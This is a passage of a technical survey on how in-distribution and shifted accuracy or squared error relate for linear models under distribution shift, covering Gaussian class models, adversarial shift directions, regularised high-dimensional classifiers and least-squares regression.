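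With limited data the solutions are less exact, but Miller and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation. They used 500 coordinates, of which 490 had noise variance 1/2 and ten, chosen at random, had variance 1/200. The class mean was a random vector of length 1. If each coordinate had its average share of the signal, the ten quiet coordinates alone would allow an accuracy of 97.7% and the other 490 together 91.9%. Adding isotropic noise of variance 1/8 would reduce these to 65.3% and 89.5%. (Their appendix also states the added variance as the average of the original variances, about 0.49, which would reduce them to 58% and 84%.)

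The researchers trained logistic and ridge regression on 100 to 2,000 examples, and the points did not follow a line. The models with high shifted accuracy were those with strong ridge penalties. Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not reach good shifted accuracy. This may be because that penalty tends to concentrate the weights on a few coordinates, and the most useful few here are the quiet ones.

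Whether the penalty helps depends on the shift. If the shift instead removed the noise from the second feature, a large weight on that feature would be an advantage, and the penalty would do harm.

### A shift direction chosen against a model

The other way to break the linear relation is to change the direction of the class means. In the spherical model, a classifier's distance from the line is τ/(γσ) times the component of the shift direction Δ along θ. This distance is small when Δ is random, but it may not be when someone who knows the model chooses Δ.

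Miller and colleagues consider an adversary who picks a target classifier θ* and sets Δ = cθ*/‖θ*‖, with c between −1 and 1. The component of Δ along θ* is then c in any dimension. Their simulation used c = −0.03. With τ = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032, this moves the class mean by 0.015, half the noise standard deviation of a single coordinate. The random shift in the earlier simulation was 33 times as long. The target's shifted probit still drops by 0.47, nearly ten times the typical deviation of 0.05 under a random direction. A target with 90% in-distribution accuracy would have 66% shifted accuracy instead of the 82% that the line predicts. With c = −1, the target would misclassify practically every shifted input.

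The other classifiers lose 0.47 times the cosine of their angle with the target. A classifier with nearly the same weights as the target therefore loses nearly as much, and one at right angles to it loses nothing. Since equally accurate classifiers can point in many directions, in-distribution accuracy no longer determines shifted accuracy.

Attacks on image classifiers usually compute a new perturbation for each model. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of length ε moves every input straight towards the decision boundary, and the probit falls by ε/σ. This drop is the same for all linear classifiers, so they would lie on a line with slope 1 and a negative intercept. The proof that the intercept is zero doesn't apply here, because each model is tested on its own shifted distribution.

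The more common attack on images limits the change in each coordinate to ε. The probit then falls by (ε/σ) · (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|)/‖θ‖. This drop is ε/σ if the classifier uses a single coordinate and √d · ε/σ if it weights all coordinates equally, so it depends heavily on the training method. The same is true of networks. Miller and colleagues note that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have 0 to 10% accuracy under a standard attack of this type, while networks trained to resist it can have about 65%, with 91% on unmodified images.

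### Pretraining data with information about the shift

Training data can also carry information about Δ, which can improve shifted accuracy. Many models are pretrained on a large general dataset and then trained on examples from the training distribution. If the general dataset has something in common with the shifted data, the weights are no longer independent of Δ, and their component along Δ can be positive and much larger than chance would allow, which puts the model above the line.

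Miller and colleagues simulated this with a third distribution, whose class mean is μ'' = μ' + τΔ̃, where μ' is the shifted mean and Δ̃ is another random direction. The third distribution is therefore similar but not identical to the shifted one. Its noise variance is twice that of the training data. They trained logistic regression on the training data plus 0, 50 or 100 examples from the third distribution. The extra examples raised shifted accuracy and lowered in-distribution accuracy. Models trained with the same number of extra examples fell roughly on one line, and the line differed for each number.

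A simpler training method makes the separate lines understandable. Let θ be the average of yx over all training examples, which estimates a mixture aμ + bμ'', where a and b are the shares of ordinary and extra examples. In high dimensions, μ, Δ and Δ̃ are nearly at right angles. With μ of length 1, α = 0.7, τ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the ratio of the two probits is then about

(0.7a + 0.74b) / (a + 0.7b).

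Without extra data, the slope is the usual 0.70. With 100 ordinary and 50 extra examples it is 0.79, and with 100 of each, 0.85. Random errors in the weights lengthen θ, which reduces both probits by the same factor, so they move a model along its line without changing the slope. In-distribution accuracy falls because the components along Δ and Δ̃ add noise there but no signal. With equal shares and no random error in the weights, the in-distribution probit is 8% lower than with μ alone.

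The extra data must be related to the shift to change the ratio. If their mean were 0.7μ + 0.5Δ̃, with no component along Δ, the ratio would stay at 0.70 for any mixture. The model therefore allows both outcomes that Miller and colleagues observed in real networks. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and for satellite images, but followed a different relation for wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet contains more varied viewpoints than the wildlife training set, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead. This fits the model, but it is an explanation after the fact, since nobody can measure the direction Δ for photographs and check whether ImageNet contains it.

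### A feature whose link to the label changes

A shift can also change how a feature relates to the label. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a Gaussian model with one feature that always follows the label and one that follows it only in a certain share of cases. Let both features have noise variance 1, with a signal of 1 in the reliable feature and 2 in the unreliable one. A classifier with weights (1, w) then has accuracy Φ((1 + 2w)/√(1 + w²)) on inputs where the unreliable feature follows the label, and Φ((1 − 2w)/√(1 + w²)) on the rest. Suppose the unreliable feature follows the label in 95% of the training distribution and 50% of the shifted one.

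| Weight w on the unreliable feature | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 61.1% |

Here, models that are more accurate in distribution are less accurate after the shift. In the extreme case, where the agreement changes from 100% to 0%, the shift flips the sign of one coordinate of the class mean, and the converse above rules out a common line.

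The training method also matters here because it influences w. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) adds more noise features to a similar model and reports that linear classifiers that model the inputs of each class can be more robust to the shift than those that fit the boundary directly. Under a scale shift, the choice of training method could not move a model off the line.

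Features that do not predict the label can still reduce accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considers data in which a few signal features determine the label exactly and the shift adds a random vector only to the remaining nuisance features. Suppose a classifier gives K nuisance features nonzero weights of similar size, and the shift to each feature lowers the classifier's score on average. The total average drop grows in proportion to K, but the random spread around it grows only as √K. For K = 100, weights of 0.1, an average push of 0.5 per feature and a spread of 1, the score falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The prediction for an input with a score of 2 would then almost certainly change from +1 to −1. The same shift makes predictions of −1 more secure, so it reduces accuracy on one class and protects the other unless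 the shifted data mix several directions.

Such weights arise when some training labels are wrong and the classifier uses the nuisance features to memorise every wrong label. In a linear simulation with wrong labels by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. With correct labels, both accuracies rose together.

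## Regularised training in high dimensions: why different training choices give one curve

In the Gaussian class model, classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy have different accuracies after a shape shift. That result covers all weight vectors, including many that no training method would produce. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) considers only weights produced by regularised training. In high dimensions, the in-distribution and shifted accuracies of these classifiers lie on a single curve under a wide class of shape shifts.

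In their model, all inputs come from one normal distribution centred on zero, with no separate class means, and the label depends on the weighted sum β*ᵀx. The correct label is the sign of this sum, although some training labels may be wrong. The shift changes only the covariance of the inputs, so it is a covariate shift.

A classifier with weights θ makes an error when θᵀx and β*ᵀx have opposite signs, and its accuracy is 1 minus its error rate. Accuracy is measured against the correct labels, so weights in the direction of β* have 100% accuracy on any distribution. If a share p of the test labels were flipped at random, a true error rate of E would be measured as p + (1 − 2p)E. This would change the measured accuracies but not the ranking of the models, as long as p is below one half.

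### What training does to the weights

Training minimises the sum of a loss over the n examples plus a ridge penalty. Suppose for now that the training inputs have the same variance in every direction. The trained weights then have a simple form in high dimensions:

θ ≈ aβ* + bz,

where a and b are numbers and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The first term is the part of the truth that the classifier has learned, and the second is estimation noise.

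This follows from symmetry. Suppose we rotate all the training inputs in a way that leaves β* in place. The rotated data is as probable as the original, because the inputs have the same distribution in every direction and the labels depend on them only through β*ᵀx, which doesn't change. The loss depends on the inputs only through θᵀx, and the penalty depends only on the length of θ, so training on the rotated data gives the rotated weights. All rotated versions of θ are therefore equally likely, and the part of θ perpendicular to β* points in a uniformly random direction. In high dimensions, such a direction is nearly the same as a rescaled vector of independent normal numbers.

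*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) proves the symmetry result for logistic regression without a penalty, where it is exact at every sample size and dimension. The same proof works with a ridge penalty and with other losses. It also works for gradient descent that starts at zero and stops early, which the theorem of LeJeune and colleagues does not cover.

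Symmetry does not determine a and b, so LeJeune and colleagues use a theorem from *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* by Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021). It shows that in the proportional limit a and b converge to fixed values, which can be found by solving a small system of equations. The theorem requires a convex loss that meets some technical conditions, as the squared and logistic losses do. Changing the loss, the sample size, the penalty or the label noise changes a and b but not the form of the weights.

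The training inputs may also vary only within a subspace, with equal variance in every direction inside it. The data then contain no information about the weights outside the subspace, and the penalty sets those weights to zero. So θ is the projection of aβ* + bz onto the subspace.

### From correlation to error

The sums β*ᵀx and θᵀx are jointly normal with mean zero. If ρ is their correlation, then

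error = arccos(ρ)/π.

To see why, suppose first that the inputs have equal variance in all directions. Only the part of x in the plane through β* and θ affects the two signs, and its direction is uniformly distributed around a circle. Each weight vector assigns the label +1 to one half of the plane. The two labels differ on two wedges, each as wide as the angle between β* and θ. Together the wedges cover 2·angle/2π = angle/π of the circle, and the cosine of the angle is ρ. If the variances are unequal, a linear change of coordinates makes them equal without changing either sum, so the formula still holds.

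For example, a correlation of 0.951 corresponds to an angle of 18° and an error of 10%. A 1% error requires an angle of only 1.8°, because the true boundary runs through the middle of the cloud, where the inputs are densest.

Write E for the error on the training distribution. Since ρ = cos(πE), we have tan²(πE) = 1/ρ² − 1. Now choose units in which the squared coefficients of β* average 1 and β*ᵀx has variance 1. The covariance of the two sums is then a, and the variance of θᵀx is a² + b². (The cross term between β* and z averages out, since it is of order 1/√d.) So ρ = a/√(a² + b²), and

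tan(πE) = b/a.

The error depends only on b/a, the ratio of noise to signal in the weights. Zhao and colleagues show that unpenalised logistic regression gives weights that are too large on average (a > 1). This does not affect accuracy if b is too large by the same factor.

### The curve

Three numbers describe the shift. (LeJeune and colleagues write γ, μ and κ for g, u and k.)

- g is the true signal kept. It is the shifted variance of β*ᵀx that comes from directions present in training, divided by the original variance.
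- u is the total shifted variance of β*ᵀx divided by the part that comes from directions present in training. It is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 if some of the signal lies in unseen directions.
- k is the weight on estimation noise, that is, the factor by which the shift multiplies the variance of the noise term bzᵀx.

The variances and the covariance change as follows.

| Quantity | Training distribution | Shifted distribution |
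|---|---|---|
| Variance of β*ᵀx | 1 | ug |
| Covariance of β*ᵀx and θᵀx | a | ag |
| Variance of θᵀx | a² + b² | a²g + b²k |

The covariance entry assumes that the two covariance matrices have the same axes, so that seen and unseen directions don't mix. If E′ is the shifted error and ρ′ the shifted correlation, then

1/ρ′² = ug(a²g + b²k)/(ag)² = u + u(k/g)(b/a)².

The left side is 1 + tan²(πE′), and b/a is tan(πE), so

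1 + tan²(πE′) = u + u(k/g) · tan²(πE).

This is Theorem 3(b) of LeJeune and colleagues, who write it with the secant function, using sec² = 1 + tan². Since a and b enter only through their ratio, which the original error determines, all the training choices lead to the same curve. If no signal lies in unseen directions, u = 1 and the formula becomes

tan(πE′) = √(k/g) · tan(πE).

Suppose that one fifth of the inputs carry the whole signal, and that the shift leaves their variance at 1 but raises the variance of the other, unused inputs to 4.75. Then g = 1 and k = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4.75 = 4, so k/g = 4. A trained classifier gives the unused inputs small random weights, where a perfect one would ignore them, and the shift amplifies the resulting noise. If the variance of the unused inputs instead falls to 1/16, k is 0.25 and the shift makes the task easier. LeJeune and colleagues call a shift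 task-independent if g = k, meaning that it scales the true signal and the estimation noise equally.

| Original error | Shifted error, k/g = 4, u = 1 | Shifted error, k/g = 1/4, u = 1 | Shifted error, k/g = 1, u = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 2.5% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 30.8% | 11.1% | 22.6% |
| 30% | 38.9% | 19.2% | 31.4% |
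| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

For the 10% row of the second column, tan(18°) is 0.325. Doubling it gives 0.650, the tangent of 33.0°, and 33.0/180 is 18.3%.

In the last column, the shifted error has a floor. With u = 1.14, about an eighth of the shifted variance of β*ᵀx comes from directions that never varied in training. The classifier has zero weight in those directions, so even a perfect fit to the training distribution leaves a shifted error of arctan(√0.14)/π, or about 11.4%, which more data from that distribution cannot reduce.

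### Moving along the curve

Ridge regression shows how training choices change b/a. Let d = 800, and let the labels be β*ᵀx plus noise of variance 0.2. With n training examples and no penalty, a = 1 and b² = 0.2d/(n − d), which is 0.8 when n = 1,000. The best penalty shrinks both a and b, but b by a larger factor, so b/a falls. A very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the sum of yx over the examples, which gives (b/a)² = 1.2d/n.

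| Training choice | b/a | Original error | Shifted error, k/g = 4, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, very large penalty | 0.98 | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 examples, no penalty | 0.89 | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| 1,000 examples, best penalty | 0.62 | 17.6% | 28.3% |
| 4,000 examples, no penalty | 0.22 | 7.0% | 13.4% |

Because the curve always rises, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error also has the lowest shifted error. In the earlier example with unequal noise, by contrast, a stronger penalty reduced in-distribution accuracy but improved shifted accuracy. The result also does not carry over to squared error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani show that the best penalty for squared error under a shift can be negative when the training inputs have equal variances.

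LeJeune and colleagues simulated the model with 800 dimensions and 1,000 examples, with u about 1.14 and k = 5g. They trained ridge and logistic regression on binary labels that were correct 80% of the time, and ridge regression on the exact values of β*ᵀx, each with a range of penalties. The models lie close to the predicted curve regardless of the loss or type of label. The agreement is only approximate at this size, and over short stretches of a sequence of models, the shifted error sometimes rises slightly as the original error falls slightly.

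The curve also requires that the shift not depend on the estimation noise z. Someone who knew the trained weights could choose a covariance that amplifies that noise, much as the adversary in the Gaussian class model chose a direction against a target.

### How close the curve is to a probit line

For u = 1, taking logarithms gives

log tan(πE′) = log tan(πE) + ½ log(k/g),

which is a straight line of slope 1 if both errors are transformed by log tan(π·). LeJeune and colleagues call this transformation "strikingly similar" to the probit. They suggest that the probit lines of Miller and colleagues may therefore come from shifts with u = 1 and k different from g.

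Their evidence is the inequality

|½Φ(v/√2) − arctan(eᵛ)/π| ≤ 0.01 for all v.

If v = log tan(πE), the second term is E, so 2E is close to Φ(v/√2) and v is close to √2 · Φ⁻¹(2E). The inequality is correct but compares the transformation with the probit of twice the error, whereas Miller and colleagues plot the probit of the accuracy, which is the probit of the error with its sign reversed. The factor of 2 makes a large difference near chance. At an error of 50%, the ordinary probit is 0 and the probit of twice the error is infinite.

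The approximation is poor for models with low error, even for twice the error, because a tolerance of 0.01 is as large as a 1% error. When the true error is 1%, the term ½Φ(v/√2) is only 0.36%. For k/g = 4, the approximation predicts that the shift raises the probit of twice the error by 0.49, whatever the original error. The actual increase is 0.55 when the original error is 20% and 0.30 when it is 1%.

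On ordinary probit axes, the curve for k/g = 4 bends:

| Original error | Probit of original accuracy | Probit of shifted accuracy | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

As the original error approaches 50%, the slope falls to √(g/k), which is 0.5 here. As the error approaches zero, the slope returns to 1. A milder shift bends the curve less, since √(g/k) is then closer to 1.

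The bend would be visible on a plot with a wide range of models. A straight line through the 1% and 40% rows predicts a shifted accuracy of 75.0% for a classifier with 80% original accuracy, but the curve gives 69.2%. The bend would be hard to see among good models, because between the 1% and 10% rows the curve stays within 0.2 percentage points of a line with slope 1.10 and intercept −0.51. These values are close to the slope and offset of the seven CIFAR-10 models, which no scale shift of the Gaussian class model can reproduce. But the comparison with ten-class data is loose, and the much larger set of models that Miller and colleagues tested follows a straight line over a wider range.

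The two models also differ in how much the shift increases error. In this section's model, the shift multiplies small errors by the constant factor √(k/g), so an error of 1% becomes 2% when k/g = 4. In the Gaussian class model with slope 0.7, the factor is larger for more accurate classifiers.

### What rescaling does

Multiplying the covariance by a constant affects the two models differently. Doubling it lowers every accuracy above 50% in the Gaussian class model, but leaves every accuracy unchanged in the single-cloud model, where g = k = 2 and u = 1, so E′ = E.

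The difference arises because the covariance represents different things in the two models. In the Gaussian class model, it describes only the noise around the class means, so scaling it leaves the means unchanged. In the single-cloud model, it describes all the variation in the inputs, including the signal. Stretching all inputs by the same factor stretches β*ᵀx and θᵀx equally, and neither changes sign. The Gaussian class model behaves the same way if the means and the noise are stretched by the same factor, since α = γ gives a slope of 1.

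So a scale shift with slope 0.7 has no direct counterpart here. A shift in the single-cloud model lowers accuracy only if it amplifies the estimation noise more than the signal, or adds signal in unseen directions.

The invariance holds for accuracy measured against the correct labels. If test labels were drawn at random with probabilities that depended on β*ᵀx, as in logistic regression, larger inputs would make the labels more certain and raise the measured accuracy.

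### Unequal variances in the training data

The curve depends heavily on the assumption that the training inputs have the same variance in every direction in which they vary. The preprint of *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) gives the weights for a general training covariance. Along an axis with training variance λ, they are

θⱼ = (aλβ*ⱼ + b√λ zⱼ)/(λ + q),

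with a third number q that acts as an effective penalty. If λ is 1 on every axis, the denominator is the same everywhere and cancels from the error. If the variances differ, q changes the relative sizes of the weights, and a and b are no longer enough.

For example, let half the inputs have training variance 9 and half variance 1, let all coefficients of β* have the same size, and let the shift swap the two variances. Training without a penalty gives q = 0 and noise of variance b²/λ in each weight. A very large penalty gives weights proportional to aλβ*ⱼ + b√λ zⱼ, which tend to be much larger for inputs that had high variance in training. If each method has just enough data to reach an original error of 10%, the shifted error is 19.3% without a penalty and 29.9% with the very large one, so one curve cannot contain both models.

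The unpenalised models still lie on one curve. Zhao and colleagues point out that without a penalty, a change of coordinates can make unequal variances equal, and the fitted weights change accordingly. In the new coordinates, the shift multiplies the variances by r/λ, which is 1/9 for half the inputs and 9 for the other half. The earlier formula then applies with g = 1, k = 4.56 and u = 1. The change of coordinates does not preserve a ridge penalty, because the penalty measures the length of θ in the original coordinates.

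The general theorem for classification covers arbitrary covariances, but it is a test for whether a curve exists. The error satisfies 1 + tan²(πE) = A(q) + B(q) · (b/a)², where A and B depend on the covariance, β* and q. The shifted error has the same form with functions A′ and B′. A common increasing curve exists only if there are constants m > 0 and h such that, for every positive q,

B′(q) = m · B(q) and A′(q) = m · A(q) + h.

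The curve is then a straight line in the transformed errors 1 + tan²(π·), and the theorem shows that no other increasing curve is possible. A shift that multiplies the whole covariance by a constant satisfies the condition, with m = 1 and h = 0, but the swap in the example does not. The proof handles the general case, which supports LeJeune and colleagues' statement that their simplifying assumptions come "at little expense of generality", but many shifts fail the condition once the training variances are unequal.

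### Other penalties

The symmetry argument also fails if the penalty depends on the choice of axes, as an ℓ1 penalty (a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights) does. With equal training variances, the ℓ1 penalty moves each value aβ*ⱼ + bzⱼ towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that amount.

In the earlier example, one fifth of the inputs carry the signal, and their coefficients are ±2.24 in units where the squares average 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a penalty that moves each value by 1, about 95% of the unused inputs get a weight of exactly zero. The original error is 12.4%, and the shift with k/g = 4 raises it only to 13.3%. A ridge model with the same original error would have a shifted error of 21.9%, because its weights on the unused inputs all contribute noise.

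In this case the ℓ1 penalty puts the model well below the ridge curve for error, and so above it for accuracy. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues with a few quiet coordinates, the same kind of penalty did not give good shifted accuracy. Whether it helps depends on which inputs the shift makes noisier. LeJeune and colleagues show that penalties of this type, which sum a separate term for each weight, still give the common curve if g = k. The shift then affects the signal and the noise equally, so how they are distributed over the inputs doesn't matter.

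### Other ways to score the models

The choice of score also matters. Researchers often evaluate classifiers by the loss used for training, for instance the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where the margin m is θᵀx multiplied by the correct label. Both losses depend on the length of θ as well as its direction, so the ratio b/a does not determine them.

Doubling all inputs is enough to break the relation. A classifier with zero weights has a margin of 0 on every input, so its hinge loss is 1 before and after the shift. If weights in a direction that is better than guessing but imperfect are scaled up from zero, the average hinge loss starts at 1, falls, and eventually rises without limit, because the loss on misclassified inputs keeps growing. At some scale the loss is 1 again. Doubling the inputs has the same effect as doubling these weights, which pushes the loss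 above 1. The two classifiers therefore have the same original loss but different shifted losses. The same argument works for the logistic loss, with log 2 in place of 1.

LeJeune and colleagues found the same failure in a simulation with a million random draws, in which g = k = 1 and u = 1.2. They varied only a and held b and the effective penalty fixed. The misclassification errors followed a rising curve, but the logistic and hinge losses did not. They conclude that misclassification error is the better score for choosing between models on validation data if the models will face a shift. (For squared error, their theorem gives a straight line, but only if g = k.)

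### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The formula arccos(ρ)/π requires β*ᵀx and θᵀx to be jointly normal. Loureiro and colleagues computed covariances from full datasets of real images, used a Gaussian model to predict how the error falls as the number of training examples grows, and compared the predictions with the results of training. For ridge regression on pictures of clothing, the predicted squared error was accurate, but the predicted classification error was clearly wrong. The squared error of ridge regression depends on the data only through averages of products of two variables, whereas classification error depends on the whole distribution.

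For logistic regression, the prediction similarly failed on real CIFAR-10 images of animals and other objects but worked on artificial images from a neural network trained to imitate CIFAR-10, with labels from another network. These experiments tested the error on one distribution, not the relation between errors on two, so real images could still give a common curve. That curve need not follow the tangent formula, though. When LeJeune and colleagues fitted the formula to networks trained on handwritten digits, they chose u and k/g separately for each network.

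## Squared error in linear regression

For least squares without a penalty, the in-distribution and shifted squared errors lie on a line through the origin on linear axes. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) start with this case in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, then add random features.

### The slope for least squares

Let the labels be β*ᵀx plus noise of variance σ_ε², with normal inputs of mean zero. Along each axis of the training covariance, the training inputs have variance λ and the shifted inputs have variance r. If n is greater than d + 1, Proposition 3.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives the expected error of least squares:

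shifted error = σ_ε² · d/(n − d − 1) · average of r/λ,

where the average runs over the d axes. The error compares the prediction θᵀx with β*ᵀx, so it excludes the label noise on the test point.

On the training distribution, r equals λ on every axis and the average is 1. Dividing one error by the other gives

shifted error = (average of r/λ) · in-distribution error.

Changing n or the noise changes both errors by the same factor and moves the model along this line. The slope depends only on the two covariances.

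The slope follows from the symmetry argument used for regularised classifiers. With no penalty, rescaling every axis to a training variance of 1 does not change the predictions. After rescaling, the estimation error w = θ − β* points in a uniformly random direction. If the two covariances have the same axes, the in-distribution error is w₁² + … + w_d², and the shifted error is the same sum with each term multiplied by its r/λ. Each coordinate contributes on average 1/d of the squared length of w, so the slope is the average of r/λ. The other factor, d/(n − d − 1), is the average squared length of w when σ_ε² = 1. For d = 1, it is the average reciprocal of a sum of n squared standard normal variables, which is 1/(n − 2).

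### An example with two groups of axes

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate their results with a family of shifts that imitates real data, where a few directions often have much more variance than the rest. In the version used here, a quarter of the axes have λ = 3 and the others have λ = 1/3, so the average is 1. The shifted variance r is proportional to λ^p, rescaled so that it also averages 1. There is no shift at p = 1. At p = 0, all axes have equal variance after the shift, and at p = 2, the variances differ more than in training.

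For p = 0, the slope is ¼ · (1/3) + ¾ · 3 = 2.33.

| p | r where λ = 3 | r where λ = 1/3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

With d = 100, n = 201 and σ_ε² = 1, the in-distribution error is 1.00, and the shifted error is 2.33 for p = 0 and 0.43 for p = 2. With n = 1,101, the three errors are 0.10, 0.23 and 0.04.

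The slope is large when the shift gives more weight to axes that varied little in the training data. Label noise makes the coefficients on these axes hard to estimate. The variance of a coefficient estimate is σ_ε²/(λ(n − d − 1)), which is nine times as large for λ = 1/3 as for λ = 3. In distribution, every axis still contributes equally to the error, because a small λ also limits how much a poorly estimated coefficient affects predictions. The shift to p = 0 removes that limit, and the poorly sampled axes then cause 96% of the error.

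More generally, Proposition 3.2 of Tripuraneni and colleagues shows that the slope is at most 1 if the total variance does not grow and r/λ never decreases as λ increases. Multiplying all shifted variances by a constant multiplies the slope by the same constant, but such rescaling does not affect the accuracy of a linear classifier in the single-cloud model.

The best training distribution is therefore not always the test distribution. Suppose the test variances are 3 on a quarter of the axes and 1/3 on the rest. Training inputs with variances 2 and 2/3 on those axes have the same total variance, but the average r/λ is 0.75, so the error is 25% lower than when training on the test distribution. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026), which studies ridge regression on mixed training data, uses the term "positive distribution shift" for gains from training on a different distribution.

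The slope describes an average over training sets. A single model's error ratio is a weighted average of r/λ with random weights. For p = 0, the standard deviation of this ratio is about 0.35 when d = 20 and about 0.07 when d = 500. The scatter around the line therefore disappears in the proportional limit.

Changing n and changing the noise level move the two errors along the same line only when the test labels are noiseless. Noisy test labels add σ_ε² to both errors. For p = 0, changing n then still gives a slope of 2.33, but the line passes through the point where both errors equal σ_ε² instead of the origin. Changing the noise level at n = 2d + 1 gives a line through the origin with slope 3.33/2 = 1.67.

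### Directions that never varied in training

As λ goes to zero on an axis where r stays positive, the slope grows without limit. At λ = 0, least squares has no unique solution, and LeJeune and colleagues handle this case with a ridge penalty. In their subspace model, the training inputs vary only within one subspace and the shifted inputs only within another, with variance 1 in every direction inside each subspace. They motivate the model with the features of an object detector on two image collections.

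With unlimited training data and penalty constant κ, the trained weights are a times the projection of β* onto the training subspace, where a = 1/(1 + κ). Write the noiseless label β*ᵀx as s + t, where s is the contribution of the training subspace and t that of all other directions. The model predicts a·s, so

shifted error = (1 − a)² Var(s) + 2(1 − a) Cov(s, t) + Var(t),

with the variances and the covariance taken over shifted inputs. On the training distribution, t is zero and the error is (1 − a)² times a constant. The relation is therefore a straight line in κ exactly when s and t are uncorrelated after the shift. (LeJeune and colleagues include test noise in this model. It adds a constant to each error and leaves the slope alone.)

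Their Theorem 1 lists three conditions, each of which is enough for a line:

- (a) One subspace contains the other. If the shifted inputs stay inside the training subspace, t is always zero. If the shifted subspace is the larger one, s and t depend on perpendicular directions of equal variance and are uncorrelated.
- (b) β* lies in the training subspace. Then t is zero and the trained weights are aβ*. The errors are (1 − a)²‖β*‖² in distribution and (1 − a)²‖β_Q‖² after the shift, where β_Q is the projection of β* onto the shifted subspace. The slope is ‖β_Q‖²/‖β*‖², which cannot exceed 1.
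- (c) The coefficients of β* are random and uncorrelated, with equal variance. The covariance of s and t is then zero on average over β*, so the line holds for the expected errors. In high dimensions, a single draw of β* comes close to the average.

Otherwise, models with lower error in distribution can have higher error after the shift. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the training inputs vary only along the first axis, the shifted inputs vary only along the diagonal (1, 1), and β* = (1, −1). Every shifted input then has a noiseless label of 0. A model that fits the training data perfectly has an error of 0 in distribution and 0.5 after the shift, while a model that always predicts zero has errors of 1 and 0. If β* = (1, 1) instead, the two errors fall together, but they follow a curve rather than a line.

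### Why squared error needs a stricter condition than accuracy

With limited data and equal training variances, the trained weights have the form aβ* + bz, as they did for classifiers. The same three numbers describe the shift: the true signal kept, g, the weight on estimation noise, k, and the ratio u, which exceeds 1 if some signal lies in unseen directions. In units where β*ᵀx has variance 1 in training, the same variances and covariances now give

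in-distribution error = (1 − a)² + b²

shifted error = g(1 − a)² + kb² + g(u − 1).

The term (1 − a)² is the error from shrinking the signal, and b² is the error from noise in the weights. If g = k, the shift multiplies both by the same factor, and

shifted error = g · in-distribution error + g(u − 1).

LeJeune and colleagues state this line in Theorem 3(a) and show that no increasing relation exists when g and k differ. Accuracy followed a common curve for any g and k because it depends only on the ratio b/a, but squared error depends on a and b separately. The table uses the earlier shift with g = 1, k = 4 and u = 1, and ridge regression trained on 1,000 examples with d = 800 and label noise of variance 0.2. It compares a model trained without a penalty to one whose penalty shrinks the signal to a ninth of its size. The last two columns use the sign of the output as a class label.

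| Penalty | a | b/a | In-distribution squared error | Shifted squared error | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 76.8% | 66.2% |
| Strong | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 76.8% | 66.2% |

The two models have the same accuracy and the same squared error in distribution. After the shift, their accuracies are still equal, but their squared errors differ by a factor of nearly four. The unpenalised model's error comes entirely from estimation noise, which the shift quadruples, while nearly all of the penalised model's error comes from shrinkage, which the shift leaves unchanged.

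LeJeune and colleagues checked the line for g = k in a simulation with the same d, n and noise. The training inputs varied in 90% of the dimensions and the shifted inputs in 80%, with 70% in common, and the shift doubled the variance. This gives g = 1.56, so the predicted shifted error, in the units of the simulation, is 1.56 times the in-distribution error plus 0.20. As the penalty increased, both errors fell and then rose, but the points stayed close to the line throughout.

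### Ridge penalties when training variances differ

If the training variances are unequal, the condition g = k is no longer enough. The general theorem of LeJeune and colleagues requires the shift to multiply three averages by one constant at every value of the effective penalty q. One of them determines the error from estimation noise and is the average of λ²/(λ + q)² in distribution and of rλ/(λ + q)² after the shift. In the two-group example with p = 0, the ratio of the shifted average to the in-distribution average is 2.33 without a penalty and falls towards 0.43 as the penalty grows, so the least-squares line cannot also hold for penalised models. If λ takes finitely many distinct values, this average meets the condition at every q only if the mean of r over the axes sharing each λ is the same multiple of that λ.

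Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, give a formula for the shifted error of ridge regression that makes the failure easy to see. Let n = 2d and σ_ε² = 1, and let β* have random coefficients of equal variance whose squares sum to 1. Training minimises the average squared error plus κ times the sum of the squared weights. For p = 0 in the proportional limit, the errors are:

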